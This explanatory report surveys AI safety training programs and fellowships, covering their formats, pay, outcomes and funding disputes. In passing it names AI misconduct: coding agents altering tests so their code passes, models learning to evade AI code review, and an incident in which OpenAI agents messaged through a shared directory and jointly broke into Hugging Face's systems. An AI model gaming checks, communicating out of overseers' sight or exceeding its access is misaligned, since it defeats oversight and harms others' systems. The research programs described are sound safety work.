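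ML4Good is shorter still, at eight days, with about 20 people living and studying together. It scheduled four camps in Britain and France for September and October 2026, two technical and two on governance and strategy. Teaching, housing and food are free, though most participants pay for their own travel. The technical course drew on MLAB and ARENA, but an older outline, *ML4G 2.0*, describes it as aimed at beginners in machine learning, with many more workshops on strategy and governance. Eight days is enough to find out whether you like the work and to meet others who do. Someone who has to write experiments for a fellowship project will probably need more practice afterwards.

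### Coding practice when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, so spending a month writing neural networks by hand is harder to justify than it was in 2022. ARENA used to advise people to do the exercises without an AI coding assistant, because working through details such as the calculations inside attention helps them understand the model. McDougall now leans towards letting learners use AI to work faster and do by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

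He still sees advantages in ARENA over handing a paper to a coding agent. ARENA's code has been tested, its exercises come in a sensible order, and the text explains how each method fits into the field. Participants also learn to be suspicious of results. An agent can produce a decent first version quickly, but may later alter the tests so that its code passes. In one new exercise, participants are given a failed experiment and have to work out what went wrong inside the model.

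Labs need people who can do this kind of checking. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI described how an AI model reviewed every change to the company's internal code. She warned that developers could rely too much on such reviews and that models could learn to evade them. A researcher who has never built a transformer would struggle to tell whether an AI-written interpretability experiment had measured the right thing.

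This is a good argument for writing a few central programs by hand, such as backpropagation and GPT-2, but a weaker one for hand-writing the routine code that connects a model to a test, which AI can write and a person can check quickly. No bootcamp has compared people who learned by hand with people who used AI, so the right balance is a matter of judgment.

AI also makes it easier to study alone. Kaieda worked through the exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to ask questions and set up extra experiments. ARENA's new website has an AI model that answers questions about the material. Participants' estimates of how long self-study would take should be falling if AI is already replacing the teaching. They fell for interpretability, from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 2.4 in summer 2026, but rose for neural network fundamentals, from 1.6 to 2.6 weeks between the two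 2026 rounds.

So far, bootcamps have changed their content more than their format. ARENA's plan for autumn 2026 still had participants coding in pairs for most of the program. More teaching on working with coding agents was among the most frequent requests for new material from participants in its eighth round.

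## Part-time research teams and hackathons

Part-time programs let newcomers try a research project without leaving a job or degree. Unlike bootcamp exercises, which usually have a known answer, a research project can fail for unforeseen reasons. AI Safety Camp and SPAR projects last three months, and Apart Research's hackathons last a weekend.

### AI Safety Camp: a lead recruits a team

Each edition of AI Safety Camp starts with a call for project leads. The camp accepts research leads who are at least a year into a doctorate, have finished a safety research program, or have interned at a safety organization, though other research experience can also count. Someone who wants to lead a campaign against harmful AI must have overseen similar work or show how they will recruit people who have. Candidates write a project plan, and the organizers help improve it. The organizers then publish the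 accepted plans, and each lead picks a team from the people who apply.

Project leads at AI Safety Camp don't have to be mentors. In the discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors's *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Linda Linsefors explained that proposing and leading a project is much easier than giving general mentorship, so the camp can use people whom other programs would not consider. In return, leads must work on the project themselves, and they provide most of their team's supervision.

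For the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for 32 projects, with teams of three to 23 people. For 2026, it assessed 31 research proposals, accepted 19, and was preparing about ten more projects on stopping or slowing AI development. Participants receive no salary, though some get a small stipend. In 2025, the camp offered $1,000 each to 42 people from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests, according to The Field Building Blog's *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*. Leads could ask for $1,500.

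AI Safety Camp has published summaries of at least 23 of its 32 projects from 2025, but some describe unfinished work, and the camp does not say what share of its projects produce a paper. One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation when it processes text, and submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. Another spent about six weeks training simple detectors to spot deception from a model's internal activity, submitted the results to a workshop, and continued experimenting. A third compared brain recordings with GPT-2's activity and found only small correlations, which it said needed more testing. A fourth team campaigned instead of doing research, making short videos and handing out flyers in San Francisco several days a week.

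A project from the 2024 edition began as a simple technical tool to help provide the transparency about training data that the EU's AI Act requires, to some extent, for copyright purposes. Marcel Mir, who had just finished a master's degree in technology law with a thesis on the act's transparency rules, worked on fitting the tool to European copyright and data-protection law and explaining why it was needed. That summer, the team used its work in a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office, and artists' organizations took an interest. Team members then stayed in touch with people drafting the Code of Practice, which spells out how AI companies can comply with the act, and pressed for their solution. The project received a $10,000 follow-up grant. Mir, who called the camp "my gate into AI governance", later got a job in Brussels with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The camp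 gave Mir a first chance to work on the problem with other people, though someone with that thesis might have found another way into the field.

### SPAR: a mentor takes on mentees

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, gives mentors a larger role. Kairos, a field-building organization, has run it since the spring 2025 round, as announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024). Mentors post projects, and mentees apply to the ones that interest them. Each mentor then interviews candidates and chooses among them. The pairs or teams work remotely for three months and can arrange to continue after that. They present their results at a Demo Day, which staff from safety organizations attend.

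SPAR offered more than 130 projects in its round from 16 February to 16 May 2026, about 50% more than the previous autumn. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, proposed working out how governments could monitor AI chip production under an international agreement. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to test a way of training models to flatter users less and resist attempts to get around their safeguards.

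Mentees commit five to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, and mentors two to ten, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. SPAR usually looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has been through MATS, so they are not necessarily senior researchers. In an earlier set of answers for mentors, SPAR said it paid neither mentors nor mentees, though it covered computing costs for some projects. It expected mentees to have a relevant technical background but not research experience.

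Getting a place depends a lot on fit. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places and may be looking for one particular skill. It also says that mentors have accepted many people who did not meet every listed requirement. SPAR says its projects have led to papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, as well as jobs and lasting collaborations, but it does not say how many projects had these results.

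### Apart Research: a project in a weekend

Apart Research is a nonprofit that studies harmful manipulation by AI and runs hackathons, which it calls sprints. Its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) describes a sprint held from 6 to 8 November, online and at an office in Los Angeles. The sprint responded to an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared directory during a security test and used it to exchange messages. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems together. Participants could build a contained environment for testing groups of agents, study how such groups organize, make agents' communication systems safer, or write a monitor to catch dangerous group behavior.

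Anyone could sign up, including people with no experience of AI safety. By the end of Sunday, each team had to submit a short summary and a PDF report, and could add code, slides or a recorded talk. Five online prizes totaled $4,000, including $2,000 for first place. Another $4,000 was set aside for teams in Los Angeles, where a live audience voted. Apart offered winners introductions to mentors and a faster route into its fellowship, where selected teams continue their research and work towards a paper.

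The next hackathon, on 11–13 December, is about distinguishing AI agents that act on their own from those that a person is steering. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) suggests looking at timing as one approach. An autonomous agent may act at scheduled intervals, while one under human direction may act shortly after receiving a message. A team could simulate both kinds over a weekend and check whether their timing differs in this way. The result could show whether the idea deserves more time, though it would not prove that the method works on agents whose operators are trying to hide.

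Few hackathon entries develop into further work. Apart Research's *About* page lists more than 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects, but only about 100 fellows and 60 publications. Even if every publication had started as a hackathon entry, only about one in 28 projects would have led to one. The real rate is probably lower, because Apart's own research staff also publish.

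### Unpaid hours and uneven projects

Twenty hours a week on SPAR adds up to about 250 hours over a round, and five hours a week adds up to more than 60. The Field Building Blog's author, who received a stipend from AI Safety Camp, thinks part-time programs don't need to pay stipends because so many capable people will work for free. SPAR's growth suggests that unpaid programs can fill their places, but they may not attract the best people, since some good candidates need those hours for paid work. Chris Leong, who led a team in the 2025 camp, said the stipend reduced money worries and made it easier to concentrate on the project.

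Unpaid remote participants also lose little by quitting. AI Safety Camp says its stipends are partly meant to keep people committed, and Leong found that weekly meetings helped too. The camp's summaries list team members but not how long each stayed, so dropout is hard to judge from them. Apart's totals work out to about five participants per submission. Some teams may be that big, but many people probably join a hackathon and never submit anything.

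Supervision can be thin even when a program promises it. A SPAR mentor who gives two hours a week to three mentees has 40 minutes for each. That may be enough for someone who can run experiments and just needs advice on what to try next, but a beginner who gets stuck on Monday could lose most of the week. Leads at AI Safety Camp are supposed to take part in the work, which should help, but a lead with little research experience may not notice that a project isn't working.

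AI Safety Camp accepts this risk because it wants to back people and ideas that others overlook. Tristan Williams, who led a project there, doubted that SPAR would have considered someone so inexperienced. Two of Williams's teammates went on to focus on AI safety, and at least one said the project was a significant part of the decision. But Linsefors mentioned a participant who regretted joining and felt they could have learned more elsewhere. Leong wanted the camp to filter projects more, because newcomers have trouble judging whether a plan makes sense. Linsefors replied that every lead already has to explain how their project could help.

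### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's funding

By January 2024 the camp was close to shutting down. It had set aside $255,000 of FTX money in case the bankrupt company's creditors reclaimed it, and its two organizers, Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, were working unpaid. The edition that was running had 130 participants in 26 projects. The organizers announced that they would not run another without funding. They needed at least $28,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and had $7,000 in offers there plus €5,000 from a private donor.

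Oliver Habryka gave the clearest account of why a funder had said no. He had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions. He recalled being unenthusiastic about nearly all the leads and teams for the 2023 edition. He considered funding only the ones he liked but decided there were too few. He still thought the earlier grants had been good, but he thought the leads had become much weaker, so the record of past camps was no longer a good guide. The camp had hardly approached Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, because Ellen thought its grant programs did not fit. Ellen had also publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting companies trying to build AGI.

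Thomas Kwa had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but argued that it probably no longer attracted the best people because MATS had become more prestigious. Kwa found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list, neither at a top conference. Kwa also noted that the camp had commissioned the Arb Research assessment it cited as evidence of its impact. Finally, Kwa objected that Ellen kept sharing another author's writing that Kwa considered crankery, which raised doubts about Ellen's ability to recognize good research.

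The private donor was Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who worked at the safety organization Apollo Research. Bushnaq thought he might never have entered the field without the 2022 camp, and said that about four of the six people on his team had attended one. He agreed that some of Ellen's posts were cranky, but said this had been true in 2022 as well and the program had still been excellent. He added that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so two recent ones did not amount to a collapse.

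Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants were less able on average than those at MATS. She argued that MATS could not take everyone worth training and would inevitably reject some good people by mistake, and that some camp participants later got into MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in 2021–22, thought the camp had less impact than MATS and produced weaker projects, but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper and concluded that it was clearly worth continuing. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost around $50,000, or about 17 to 83 times as much. On those figures, MATS would have to do 17 to 83 times as much for each participant to match the camp's value for money.

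Peter Barnett, another former participant, also thought the camp was probably good overall, but worried about the projects against AI development. He feared that careless advocacy would make people in AI safety look uninformed, and that newcomers might not realize how unusual some of the views were. Ellen answered that each project had a narrow scope. One, for example, would assess possible messages to the US Congress but would not run a campaign.

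The alumni made a good case that the camp had been valuable in the past, but Habryka had already granted most of that. What happened after the 2023 edition is better evidence against his criticism. One of its projects, on policy for high-risk AI, later raised $594,000, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. That is more than 40% of the $1.4 million that the camp says its projects have raised in total. Habryka may still have been right that most of the 2023 projects were weak, but a funder who judged the camp by its typical project would have missed this one.

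The camp survived, raising $65,500 on Manifund and $37,500 from other donors for the 2025 edition. Linsefors then moved back to research, leaving Robert Kralisch in charge of research projects and Ellen in charge of projects on stopping or slowing AI. In January 2025, The Field Building Blog urged the camp to let donors choose which kind of work to fund, because many wanted to support research but not advocacy, or the reverse. Ellen was reluctant, fearing that the organizers would split into factions. The camp later allowed donors to choose if they gave $5,000 or more.

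The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match donations to AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition up to $110,000. That made the camp's finances more secure, though it still has to raise money each year. In its appeal for the next edition, the camp sought $126,000 for basic costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. It also promised to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously, which partly addresses the complaints about weak projects. Larkin lists the team application period as 13 to 29 November 2026.

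## Full-time mentored research fellowships

A 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week takes 480 hours, almost twice as many as the most committed SPAR mentee works. The stipend lets people leave a job to take part.

MATS, the largest of these programs, had 31 fellows and seven mentors in its first full-scale round, which ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a round with 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and *Summer 2026* announced one with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The ratio fell from about four fellows per mentor to just over one. But some mentors share a stream and supervise projects together, so a fellow does not necessarily have a mentor to themselves.

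The winter 2027 round runs until 10 April in Berkeley and London, and the next runs from 1 June to 20 August. Besides the stipend, housing and meals, MATS pays for compute (rented processing time for training and running models), up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and $8,000 in the others. On its home page, MATS gives a single figure of $24,000, which equals three months at the lower limit. In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS now expands its initials as Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, though the older name is still common.

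### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS chooses its mentors before it admits any fellows. Staff look for suitable researchers, collect opinions from a selection committee and advisers, and propose how many fellows each mentor should get, according to MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). Applicants and streams then rank each other, and MATS sends each successful applicant one offer.

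In MATS's Anthropic stream, fellows start without a project. Researchers pitch ideas, and fellows spend about a week trying some out and looking for reasons they might fail before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on an assigned project, and the person who pitched it becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, by contrast, the mentors set the direction from the start and let fellows decide how to pursue it.

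Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is fairly common. ARC's fellows work in its offices and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. One biosecurity mentor offers 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging code.

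Halfway through the program, each fellow writes a research plan. It has to include a threat model, which explains how AI could cause a particular harm, and a theory of change, which explains how the research would help prevent it. For example, a fellow building a lie detector for AI models would need to say when a model's lies could do serious damage, who would use the detector, and what the fellow expects to finish by the end of the program.

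Former fellows graded the plans in summer 2023 and gave them an average of 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most marks on the threat model and the theory of change, and did better at laying out the work. Newcomers may find it easier to plan an experiment than to explain why the result matters. But some fellows put little effort into their plans because they already had funding or their mentor had told them to get on with the research.

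MATS holds seminars and workshops two or three times a week. It has had trouble judging how much teaching fellows want. In summer 2023 it held 23 seminars, but attendance was low, so it cut the number to 12 for the next round. That winter it also ran weekly discussions of AI strategy, and more than half of the fellows would have preferred fewer. One said the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached.

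The program ends with a symposium for fellows and the wider AI safety community. Fellows used to give ten-minute talks, but MATS (2026) describes a poster presentation instead. Posters make it easier to fit in a cohort of 120 and let visitors question fellows about their projects for as long as they like.

### What research managers do

Mentors mainly advise on the research itself. MATS also employs research managers to help with other problems that can stall a project, such as a fellow waiting for computing access, avoiding a difficult conversation with a collaborator, or being too tired to work well.

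*About my Job*, an account by a research manager who worked in London in 2025, describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes with each fellow to discuss progress and well-being, plan experiments, set goals, and work out what to ask the mentor. The manager spends roughly another hour per fellow on follow-up, such as commenting on a draft, helping with a job application or sorting out a reimbursement. In this manager's experience, asking about priorities and doubts is often enough to help a fellow, even when the manager doesn't understand the research in depth. The manager also makes an effort to criticize, because a fellow who gets only encouragement may keep running uninformative experiments.

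Some managers can review code, for instance, while others are better at helping fellows write. MATS seeks research managers with two to five years of relevant experience and offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley, according to its *Research Manager* (2026). Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, estimates that each manager has about six fellows. Managers on GovAI's UK fellowships have 10 to 15 fellows in each cohort, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*.

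Filan also roughly estimates how much work a research manager adds. Fellows say on average that research management helps them get 18% more done, which across six fellows adds up to 108%, or about one extra fellow's work. Filan calls it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. Like ARENA's figures for time saved, they are participants' own guesses, and people who like their manager may guess generously. In the winter of 2023–24, the average estimate was 14% and the median was 10%. Using the median, a manager with six fellows would add a little over half of one fellow's work.

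### Keeping support apart from evaluation

MATS's earlier service, Scholar Support, offered confidential coaching to anyone who wanted it. Mentors helped decide which fellows could continue, and funders might later ask them about fellows, so a fellow who was stuck or unhappy had a reason to hide it from the mentor. For this reason, the coaches did not share what fellows told them with mentors or anyone else evaluating fellows.

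After the summer 2023 round, MATS asked the fellows who had used this service how large a grant they would have accepted instead. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed it was not a typo. If about 30 people replied, as the totals for a similar question suggest, the mean without that fellow would be around $2,450, still more than three times the median. Ten fellows accounted for half of the coaching hours. The typical fellow got modest value from the service, and a few found it extremely useful.

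Because the coaching was confidential, mentors could not find out about problems that the coaches already knew about. In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member hold compulsory weekly check-ins with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, and send him summaries. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS then adopted this approach for most fellows and renamed the service "research management".

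When MATS repeated the grant question in the winter of 2023–24, the mean fell to $1,711 but the median rose to $1,000. Regular meetings may have helped more of the fellows who would never have booked a coach, although both the fellows and the service had changed. Mentors valued research management more highly than fellows did, at a median of $3,000.

The separation is now partial. The London manager removes anything sensitive from meeting notes before passing them to a mentor, so fellows must trust the manager to judge what is sensitive. This seems a reasonable compromise for most research problems, since a mentor who knows that a fellow is stuck can help. Fellows with a health problem or a complaint about their mentor need stricter confidentiality. MATS also has community managers, who handle conflicts and well-being.

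### The extension

About 80% of MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one. In the summer 2025 round, 75 of the 98 fellows continued. Extensions last six months by default, and fellows can later apply for another six. They can work in Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees.

So many MATS fellows stay on that extensions make up about 60% of all the time people spend in the program. By the end of an extension, fellows typically have a paper at a major machine-learning conference and a job or other position lined up, according to MATS's *Extension Program Manager*. In the first 12 weeks, a fellow may only find out whether an idea works. Fellows who took the 2024 extension generally said they were just gaining momentum when the main program, then ten weeks long, ended.

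MATS decides which fellows receive an extension based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work from the main program. The review gives some protection to fellows whose mentors are unusually hard to please. Four in five applicants for the extension are accepted, so acceptance mostly shows that a project is sound enough to continue and is weaker evidence that it is outstanding.

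The extension used to last four months, and MATS decided who received it largely on mentor endorsements and whether fellows had secured outside funding. The funding requirement gave MATS a grantmaker's independent opinion of the research, but fellows had to write proposals during an already short program. MATS now arranges the funding itself. It accepted 76% of extension applicants after the summer 2023 round, so the change does not seem to have made the extension much easier to get.

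### Whose topic, and how many people on it

LASR Labs in London and Constellation's Astra Fellowship in Berkeley have made different choices from MATS. The table compares the three programs' current terms.

| | MATS | LASR Labs | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Usually individual, sometimes shared within a stream | Team of three or four | Agreed between fellow and mentor |
| Choice of topic | Depends on the stream | Participants rank projects after a week of study | Host organizations pitch projects to technical fellows |
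| Main program | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 5 months |
| Place | Berkeley or London, occasionally remote | London | Berkeley, with a London site for UK-based fellows |
| Compute | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month | No published figure | Up to $15,000 a month for technical fellows |

A fellow who takes on a mentor's topic can start quickly, and the mentor already knows the earlier work and wants to see the result. But the fellow gets less practice at choosing a question, which is one of the hardest parts of research. Fellows in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* choose their own topics. They may notice something their supervisor has overlooked, but they can lose weeks to a question that turns out to be too big.

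In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows had complete control over their topic, and another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list. The rest were somewhere in between. One fellow in the following round said their research would have been far less valuable without the mentor's suggestions. Another welcomed the intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved. MATS has not published a comparison of how the first two groups did afterwards. For a first project, choosing from a mentor's short list is probably safer, because beginners have little basis for judging which questions they can answer in three months.

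LASR Labs starts with a "week 0" in which participants practise judging research projects. They study and criticize a handful of proposals and compare how each might reduce the risk from AI. They then say which they prefer, and LASR puts them into teams. Each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper with help from a supervisor, who may come from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute or a university.

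A LASR team of three or four people working for 12 weeks puts 36 to 48 weeks of labor into a paper. A MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension has about 38 weeks, so a LASR team can do a similar amount of work in a third of the time. Team members can also check each other's results, and it is harder to lose focus when teammates are waiting for your part. LASR argues that a team can work more rigorously than one person.

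On a team project, participants have less control and less work to show that is clearly their own. An employer reading a paper with four junior authors cannot easily tell who had the idea or who fixed the experiment when it failed. A team can also lose time to disagreements. The format works at LASR, whose teams produce papers that leading conferences accept, but LASR selects people with machine-learning experience and strong quantitative skills, who might have done well on individual projects too.

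### Three months or five

Astra now lasts five months, but Constellation scheduled the January 2026 round for three months plus a three-month extension, which is closer to the MATS model. Fellows meet a mentor and a research manager every week, as MATS fellows do. Constellation also advises people who want to start an organization.

A single five-month program lets fellows plan a bigger project and spares them from reapplying halfway through. Housing is also easier to rent for five months than for three with a possible extension. A shorter program suits people who can only get a summer away from a degree or a job. It also gives both sides an early chance to stop if the fellow dislikes research or the project fails.

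The comments from MATS's 2024 extension fellows are the best evidence that three months is too short to finish a paper. But these fellows had chosen to continue, and those who were happy to leave after ten weeks might have disagreed. Constellation expects five months there to help a person's career more than the same work done elsewhere. That is mainly an argument for working in its office, which gets more than 300 visitors a week, and doesn't show that five months is better than three.

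MATS's two-stage design seems better for people who are unsure whether they want to do research. Astra's longer commitment makes more sense for people who have already decided to change careers, as long as the program can pick the right project at the start.

### Sites and cohort size

LASR requires everyone to work in the same London office, which suits teams because members can look at a problem together as soon as it comes up. MATS usually wants fellows in Berkeley or London, but considers remote work for those with family obligations or visa problems. About half of its fellows come from outside the US.

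MATS supports J-1 visas, which are US visas for exchange visitors, but does not offer visa support at its London office. LASR, also in London, helps its participants with UK visas. Someone who needs a visa for either country may therefore find it easier to join LASR than MATS's London office.

Remote fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 round reported smaller increases than in-person fellows in the number of people they could ask for advice or collaboration. Fellows in summer 2023 rated in-person seminars 0.9 points out of ten higher than remote ones, though different speakers may explain some of the gap. Fellows value the connections they make in these programs highly. When MATS asked about the winter round, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their peers.

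A large cohort gives fellows more potential collaborators and a wider range of projects to learn about. But a small one makes it easier for fellows to get to know each other and the researchers in the building, as in Constellation's first Astra cohort, which had about 20 places. When MATS fellows visited FAR Labs, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, as a group, some were dissatisfied with the lunch because there were so many fellows for each person who worked there.

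Fellows do not seem to have become less satisfied with MATS as it grew. Their average rating of how likely they were to recommend it rose from 8.9 out of ten in summer 2023 (60 fellows) to 9.2 in the next round (63 fellows) and 9.4 in summer 2025 (98 fellows). MATS also improved other things over those years, including research management, so a smaller program with the same improvements might have scored just as well. The ratings are also weak evidence about the quality of mentoring, because new fellows have rarely had another AI safety research mentor to compare with.

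### High or low pay

Higher pay attracts people who could not otherwise afford to take part, but leaves money for fewer places. MATS faced this choice after summer 2023, when it was short of funds and paid $40 an hour. It asked former fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come without a stipend. Among the rest, the average was $3,486.

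MATS lowered its stipend to $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which would have satisfied 85% of the former fellows it surveyed. The savings paid for about 18 more fellows in a round of 63. MATS also heard of one person who had not applied because of the lower stipend. There were probably others, whom a survey of former fellows would miss. The former fellows also already knew how useful the program had been, which applicants have to guess.

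The stipend for winter 2027 is back to $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. Astra pays $2,000 a month more than MATS, but Constellation does not list housing as a benefit, and rent in Berkeley could easily use up the difference. LASR also expects participants to cover their living costs from its payment, which it raised from £11,000 to £15,000 in 2026.

MATS's survey suggests that a moderate stipend is enough for many students and people with savings. People with children or a mortgage may need more, and so may experienced engineers who would give up a large salary. A program that wants these people could pay according to need, but it would have to ask applicants about their finances.

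### Programs for theorists

MATS, LASR and Astra put most of their technical fellows on experiments with AI models. Theoretical research needs less compute and a different kind of applicant. MATS has a theory track, which includes a stream on agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and be trustworthy. Abram Demski, who mentors the stream, describes a fellow's suitability as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Strength in one is unlikely to make up for weakness in the other, because fellows need mathematics to write and check proofs and philosophy to judge which theorems matter.

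The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, run by the organization now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers for their knowledge of other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy, and pairs them with mentors who work on AI safety. At MATS, the mentor usually knows more about the research topic than the fellow does. At PIBBSS, a biologist might know far more than the mentor about how cooperation evolves, while the mentor can say which questions about AI are worth asking.

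Fellows from outside computer science could bring in ideas that computer scientists would miss. But a comparison between, say, an ant colony and a group of AI agents might sound convincing and still fail in a way that neither the fellow nor the mentor is qualified to spot. To check the comparison, the fellow would need to make a falsifiable prediction about the AI agents and test it.

Iliad, which works on the mathematics of alignment, began in 2024 with a conference. A conference lasts days, while a fellowship lasts months, and it lets a mathematician meet dozens of possible collaborators without committing to one mentor's agenda. This suits the field because a project can start with a conversation. Someone who finds a good problem this way still needs months of paid time to work on it, and usually someone who can spot errors in their proofs.

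## Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI fund and run their own fellowships, in which company researchers supervise newcomers. These programs are much like Astra and MATS. Constellation manages applications for Anthropic's program and gives fellows from both companies desks in its Berkeley office. The main difference is that the company decides which research areas to support and can hire the fellows afterwards.

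### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its fellowship program as a six-month pilot in March 2025. It planned to take 10 to 15 fellows and was mainly looking for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. Over the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, which persuaded the company that people new to the field could do useful work. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part.

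Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. In a project on subliminal learning, for example, fellows had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behavior spread the same way, even after the fellows strictly filtered the data, but only between models built on the same base model. One of the project's mentors, Owain Evans, did not work at Anthropic.

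For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the US, or a little more than $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic's call for engineering fellows starting in January 2027 lists $4,615 a week, or about $80,000 in total. MATS pays much less but also covers housing and meals. Anthropic's fellows also get about $15,000 a month for compute. They must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them.

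Fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, which let outside developers send requests to a company's models. They aim to produce something public, usually a paper. This setup rules out some questions, such as how a particular part of Claude's training data affected its behavior, but other researchers can more easily check the results, and fellows can continue the work after they leave. One group of fellows developed and released a method for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

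### Papers and job offers

Anthropic has published several sets of results, which differ in what they count.

| Source | Research | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, call for May and July 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Anthropic, call for autumn 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort |
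| Anthropic, call for January 2027 | Over 65% of all fellows have published work | Over 35% from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |

The lower percentages in the newer figures don't prove that the program got worse. Producing a paper is easier than publishing one, some people turn down job offers, and recent fellows have had less time to publish or take a job. The 80% figure could also come from very few people. If it describes the pilot, and the pilot had its planned maximum of 15 fellows, about a dozen produced papers.

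The January 2027 call is the most useful of the three because it covers the most people and includes the number who took jobs. But Anthropic does not give the size of each cohort, the teams its recruits joined or the number who went to other safety organizations. It also looks for fellows interested in working there and selects them from a very large pool. Larkin cites an estimate that about 1.6% of applicants get in. Many of those admitted could probably have found a research job without the fellowship.

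### The 2025 dispute over project topics

In August 2025, after an Anthropic researcher encouraged people to apply, a critic replied online that two papers from the previous round were not mainly about safety. One was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which found that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason longer. The paper also tested whether models try to preserve themselves, but the critic thought most of it was about ordinary performance.

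The critic objected more strongly to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. This paper introduced a way to train a model without correct answers from people, by favoring answers that are easy to predict from one another. The abstract suggested that the method could improve the training of frontier models. The critic considered the topic among those most likely to improve AI capabilities.

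There were two arguments for counting the second paper as safety research. The first was that the paper tested whether its method made a model more truthful, helpful and harmless. The critic replied that the truthfulness test covered common misconceptions, so a model could do well by knowing more rather than by being more honest. The other test consisted almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it could hardly measure harmlessness. The second argument was that the method could help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The critic replied that many different sets of values can be internally consistent, so training for consistency would not necessarily teach good ones.

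A defender of the program estimated that about one project in six was not primarily about safety and another one in six served both safety and other purposes, and considered this a good ratio. The defender argued that research often ends up somewhere unexpected, and that fellows who have spent months on a project should be able to publish what they find. The defender also guessed that capabilities work gets about 30 times as much investment as safety, so a few papers would make little difference. The critic still thought applicants should know about such projects in advance, since they might otherwise have to decide whether to refuse one.

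The discussion then turned to safetywashing, or making a company's work look more safety-focused than it is. One participant, who knew several of the researchers, said they sincerely cared about safety and might simply be wrong about what helped. Another thought sincerity was not enough, because with billions of dollars at stake, people can come to believe that whatever benefits their employer is also good for safety, much as a tobacco company's scientists might. The first participant conceded that junior people hoping for a job might not stand up to a mentor they disagreed with.

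The critic had a good argument about the second paper, since a cheaper way to train models helps capabilities even if it has other uses. But two papers from one small round are not enough to show that the program as a whole was misdescribed. The request for clearer labels was reasonable either way, and Anthropic could have met it with very little effort.

### The new tracks in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic opened its fellows program to people working on topics other than safety. USC Viterbi's *apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

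Reinforcement learning fellows may build environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring a model's attempts so it can learn from them. Anthropic lists environments for safety-related tasks as well as environments that improve Claude's abilities in the fellow's own field. Other projects in the track improve training data or learning algorithms. Fellows in the systems track may simulate how AI workloads run on a computer chip, adapt open-source software to different chips, or build infrastructure for other fellows' projects.

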